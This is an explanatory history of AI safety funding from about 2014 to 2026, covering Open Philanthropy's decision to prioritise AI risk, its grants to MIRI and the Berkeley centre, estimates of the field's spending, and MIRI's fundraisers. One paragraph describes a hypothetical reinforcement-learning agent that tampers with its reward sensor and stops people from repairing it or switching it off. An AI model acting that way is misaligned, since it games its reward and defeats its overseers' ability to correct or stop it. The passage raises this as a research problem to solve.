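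By helping to assess the competition's proposals, Open Philanthropy's staff could see how many good ones Musk's money would leave unfunded. Open Philanthropy then hired Daniel Dewey, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute, to survey the field. By 2016 Musk was concentrating on OpenAI, which he was helping to fund, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other private funder on his scale.

Open Philanthropy had better reason to wait than an ordinary donor, because it used the time to find out what it needed to know. Still, it took more than two years after it began investigating to make the cause a priority. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute were so small in 2014 that a modest grant to either was unlikely to be redundant.

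### Importance, neglect and tractability

On 6 May 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy planned to make AI risk a major priority that year. Open Philanthropy, then still part of GiveWell, judged causes by their importance, how far other funders had neglected them, and their tractability (whether money could make a difference). A cause had to do reasonably well on all three, because money is poorly spent on even a terrible danger if nobody can reduce it or if others have already paid to reduce it.

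Karnofsky based the case for importance on what he called transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He put the chance of this within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. He worried that people would misuse it, and that it might cause a catastrophic accident by pursuing a badly specified goal. He did not think an accident very likely, since he expected people to take precautions, but he thought the possible harm was great enough to matter anyway.

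He found that these dangers were neglected. Only a few organisations worked mainly on them, and some of those had substantial room for more funding. Few of their staff had much experience in mainstream AI research, and mainstream researchers had little professional reason to study the dangers.

His biggest doubt had long been about tractability. He had thought AI would change so much before it became dangerous that safety research done at the time would be useless. By 2016 he took the possibility of transformative AI within 20 years more seriously, and on that timescale the methods then in use might still be relevant. He had also talked to researchers about technical problems they could work on immediately.

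One of these problems involves reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. DeepMind's Atari-playing program used the game score as its reward. A much more capable program working outside a game might discover that it could tamper with the sensor that reports its reward, and then prevent people from repairing the sensor or switching the program off. Testing might not reveal the problem, because a weaker version of the program would not be capable enough to try this. Researchers can look for designs that avoid such behaviour without knowing what the first AGI will look like. Karnofsky added that funding people to work on problems like these would build a community of experts, which could be useful even if their first results were not.

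But GiveWell did not expect to spend a lot on the cause in 2016. Karnofsky saw few grants that were ready to make, and Open Philanthropy was shorter of senior staff time than of money. The senior staff planned to spend that time talking to researchers and looking for future grantees. One of the richest funders interested in AI safety therefore could not simply start making large grants, which supports the view that a lack of usable projects had kept the field poor. But it does not show how many projects earlier donations would have created.

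Karnofsky also looked for people who might disagree with him. His team asked to talk to 35 AI researchers outside its usual circle and had spoken to 25 by the time he wrote. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, but a few prominent researchers who seemed likely to be sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably made the field look less sceptical than it was. Karnofsky admitted that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community might be reinforcing one another's beliefs.

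### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, published that September, how he had gone from a sceptic of funding this work to an advocate. When he refused to recommend the Singularity Institute in 2012, he assumed that some group of computer scientists knew the relevant subject well. Because they did not endorse the Institute's arguments, he supposed that they had strong objections they had not bothered to publish. His own argument about tools and agents seemed a good guess at those objections.

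Karnofsky began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked in AI. He learned from them that many researchers had no particular reason for dismissing the danger. Some were not interested, and some avoided the subject for fear of looking unserious. The response to *Superintelligence* also tested his theory, because a widely read book should have drawn out any strong objections experts had. He found the published criticisms unconvincing and saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools.

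He concluded that no academic field was clearly responsible for the question, so the experts he had been deferring to did not exist. If 100 experts have studied an argument and none supports it, that is strong evidence against it, but if only three have studied it, a donor can infer almost nothing from the silence of the other 97.

It also suggests another way that embarrassment could have kept money away. A philanthropist who did not mind looking odd would still have wanted to know what AI researchers thought. If the researchers kept quiet to protect their reputations, she would have mistaken their caution for disagreement. Open Philanthropy published only Karnofsky's impression of his friends' colleagues, so nobody can say how common this was. But Karnofsky was trying to give money away as effectively as possible, and he said the experts' silence misled him for years.

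Technical progress had also weakened Karnofsky's argument about tools. Reinforcement learning made it seem that an agent might be easier to build than a tool. In deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress, a program learns from large amounts of data, and people often cannot tell how it reaches its answers. Karnofsky had imagined a tool that would show its reasoning so that a person could check it. He still thought this approach might work, but he was less confident.

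His view of MIRI also improved because it had dealt with some of his complaints about its management. He became less insistent on projects with quick, measurable results that could be used to make corrections. It seemed to him that many donors in the history of philanthropy had done great good mainly by thinking carefully about a distant goal. He knew that failures are easier to forget than successes, but thought there were enough such cases to justify others trying the same approach.

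Little of this was direct evidence that AI would be dangerous. Karnofsky had already accepted in 2011 that an unfriendly AI could cause human extinction. He mostly changed his mind about what other people's lack of interest meant and whether useful work could already begin, though he had not concluded that MIRI was doing that work.

### Two grants to MIRI

In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a one-year grant of $500,000 despite what it called strong reservations. It doubted that MIRI's approach was as promising as other kinds of safety research and found it hard to judge the quality of the results. Because it had made few grants in the field, it also worried that outsiders would read a large one as an endorsement.

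MIRI thought that present-day machine learning would probably be too hard to understand and control, and wanted to work out a theory of reasoning that might lead to safer designs. Open Philanthropy's advisers and outside reviewers examined several of MIRI's papers. In the comments on MIRI's fundraising appeal that autumn, a MIRI employee pointed out that the review had left out the only paper MIRI had sent that was written mainly to appeal to academics. This did not reassure one reader, who reported that the assessment had compared the papers with one to three years of work by an unsupervised graduate student. He found this harsh, but was worried that so much reviewing had left Open Philanthropy unconvinced.

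The same year, Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Russell. That was its largest grant in the field so far, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, and 11 times what it gave MIRI. The centre had no record yet, but Open Philanthropy had hoped leading AI researchers would take up the problem, and Russell was already one of them.

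In October 2017 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives an outside review as the main reason. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety whom other researchers considered outstanding. The review was very positive about MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. For example, it is reasonable to give each possible value of a digit of pi a one in ten chance until somebody computes the digit. A logical inductor does something similar for much harder questions, and its probabilities improve the longer it runs.

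Open Philanthropy had not previously found a researcher of this standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI. It was still sceptical because of its other advisers' views, but it now had more reason to think that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made more grants in the field by then, so a grant to MIRI no longer seemed likely to give people the wrong impression. It wanted to provide about half of MIRI's budget.

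The new grant was worth $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the previous one. A single anonymous review could affect this much money because Open Philanthropy had adopted what it called hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts that many grants will fail because a few may succeed enormously. Such a funder can support a group that most of its advisers doubt, provided at least one good judge sees value in it. This policy is closer to Pascal's mugging than GiveWell's usual recommendations are, but Open Philanthropy did not rely on a tiny chance of success. It had spent a long time looking for a reason to think the chance was larger.

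The reader who had worried about the first review made an even $1,000 bet, for charity, with Carl Shulman, an early advocate of work on AI risk. They bet on whether Open Philanthropy's next review would be more favourable to MIRI's research. Shulman won, and the reader said he was wiser for the loss.

### What the field spent

In February 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) published Sebastian Farquhar's estimates of the field's annual spending. They also appeared in a guest post on AI Impacts, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). The table shows his figures in millions of dollars.

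| Type of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical research at companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research at non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Outreach | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Training in rationality | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | not estimated |
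| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

Spending nearly doubled in 2015 and doubled again in 2016. In 2014 almost all the work took place at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Two years later more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme.

Farquhar counted organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. If a group also did other work, he estimated what share of its projects was relevant. He left out ordinary computer science that might help, such as research on checking software for errors. He tried to count money when researchers spent it rather than when a donor promised it. For the Future of Life Institute's grants, he assumed that recipients spent nothing in 2015, 37 per cent in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later.

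Musk announced his gift in January 2015, but it does not appear in that year's total. If the awards came to about $7.2 million, they may have accounted for about $2.7 million of spending in 2016, when the total rose by $3.3 million. Much of the field's growth that year would then have come from a single competition, funded mostly by Musk.

The figures for companies are especially rough. Farquhar asked researchers how much time they and others spent on safety and assumed that each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year, so the $1.6 million for 2016 represents only about five full-time researchers. He warned that when somebody moved from a poorly paid job at a charity to OpenAI, the estimated cost of their work could rise about tenfold even if the work stayed the same. Company spending is also not a donation. Without it, the total still nearly triples, from $1.75 million in 2014 to $4.96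 million in 2016.

Some of Farquhar's numbers do not quite match. He wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20 per cent in 2016, but his table shows a rise of about 61 per cent. His forecast of $10.5 million for 2017, given elsewhere in the post, also differs from the table, and most of the difference seems to come from a rationality charity that the table omits. The Future of Life Institute funded the project that produced the estimates, and its own grants feature prominently in them. These problems cast little doubt on the overall increase, because MIRI's own budgets match his figures closely and the competition certainly paid for new research.

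### MIRI's five targets

MIRI's budget grew from $950,000 in 2014 to about $1.75 million in 2016, but its share of the field's spending fell from 54 per cent to 27 per cent. Donors now had many more places to give, and MIRI had to explain why further donations should go to it.

In the summer of 2015 it published a plan for five levels of fundraising.

| Amount raised | What MIRI planned to do |
|---|---|
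| $250,000 | Keep a year's spending in reserve and hire one to three researchers in addition to the five it had or had already recruited |
| $500,000 | Expand to ten core researchers over the year and take on side projects |
| $1.5 million | Recruit leading mathematicians from around the world and offer them better terms |
| $3 million | Improve its equipment, hold specialised conferences and programming tournaments, and build up a larger reserve |
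| $6 million | Start a second research team that would approach the problem from a different angle |

The plan was a much fuller answer on room for more funding than the Singularity Institute had given Karnofsky a few years earlier. It listed what each sum would buy, but not what the research was likely to achieve. MIRI did not offer matching money. The large donors who would usually have provided it gave directly instead, so small donors did not have to wonder whether their gifts really caused the large donors to give more.

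MIRI raised $631,957 from 263 people in what Soares called its biggest fundraiser so far. This met the second target but was less than half of the third. A year later MIRI had seven technical researchers rather than ten, and it expected to spend slightly less than planned in 2016 because it had hired fewer people. At that level of funding, hiring may have limited MIRI more than money did. Raising more might still have helped, since the third target would have paid for better job offers and someone to recruit mathematicians.

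The 2016 fundraiser went less well, even though the field as a whole was growing quickly. MIRI, the field's oldest charity, wanted $750,000 and got $589,248 from 251 donors by the deadline, although gifts in November and December made up the difference. Some regular donors were giving less than usual. MIRI also told donors that once it had raised a total of $1.25 million, it did not expect further gifts to affect its plans for 2017 much.

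Cryptocurrency brought MIRI larger donations in 2017. The price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, rose from under $10 to more than $700 during the year. An Ethereum investor gave MIRI $1.01 million that summer. In December Vitalik Buterin, who invented Ethereum, gave about $764,000 to a MIRI fundraiser that raised just over $2.5 million, twice its highest target. Together, the two gifts exceeded all the contributions MIRI received in 2014.

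The donors may have cared about AI for years without having much money to give. In that case, the size of their gifts reflects the price of ether more than how worried they were. MIRI described the same pattern in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), recalling that donors with cryptocurrency had given substantially in boom years and suggesting that a fall in prices in late 2025 had reduced their giving.

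### The position in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gave roughly $46 million to AI safety in 2023, seven times Farquhar's estimate of the whole field's spending in 2016. Berger and Oehlsen mention a single $40 million call for technical research proposals in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, but they thought many promising projects were still short of money. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna gave away about $600 million across all causes in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. That figure is only a rough guide because it comes from a summary of a magazine article.

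MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years that December, seeking $6 million. It had relied partly on large gifts from 2020 and 2021, and Open Philanthropy had given it $7.7 million in 2020. MIRI (2025) explained that it expected to end the year with $10 million in reserve and to spend about $8 million in 2026. Raising $6 million would bring the reserve to its target of $16 million, or two years' spending. Without another donation, the reserve would cover 15 months.

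The money would also pay for different work. MIRI had concentrated on technical research from 2000 to about 2022, then turned to warning the public about superintelligence and persuading governments to stop companies from building it. Donors who had supported its mathematics might not want to fund a campaign, and MIRI did not know how many of its past funders would support the new work. In 2016 Karnofsky had feared that drawing attention to the danger could lead to premature regulation. A funder who still thought so would have had a reason to give elsewhere, though this does not show why any particular funder held back.

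Individual donors gave $1.8 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, added $1.6 million that it had promised only if other people matched it. The total of $3.4 million was 57 per cent of the goal. About 350 people gave, including 195 new donors. More than two-thirds of the individual donations arrived on or after Christmas Day, including $582,427 on 31 December, so the deadline seems to have prompted some people who had been putting off giving.

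Other groups raised much more that year. FAR.AI, a non-profit that does technical safety research, obtained more than $30 million in funding commitments from Coefficient Giving and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That was about nine times what MIRI raised, though some of the money may be for several years, so it is not strictly comparable with one December fundraiser. Large funders were willing to pay for AI safety, but they were selective about which groups and kinds of work they supported.

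MIRI's shortage did not last. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser, and shortly afterwards Moskovitz gave $10 million. These two donors supplied nearly four-fifths of the total, which came to about $16.3 million with the December money and roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.
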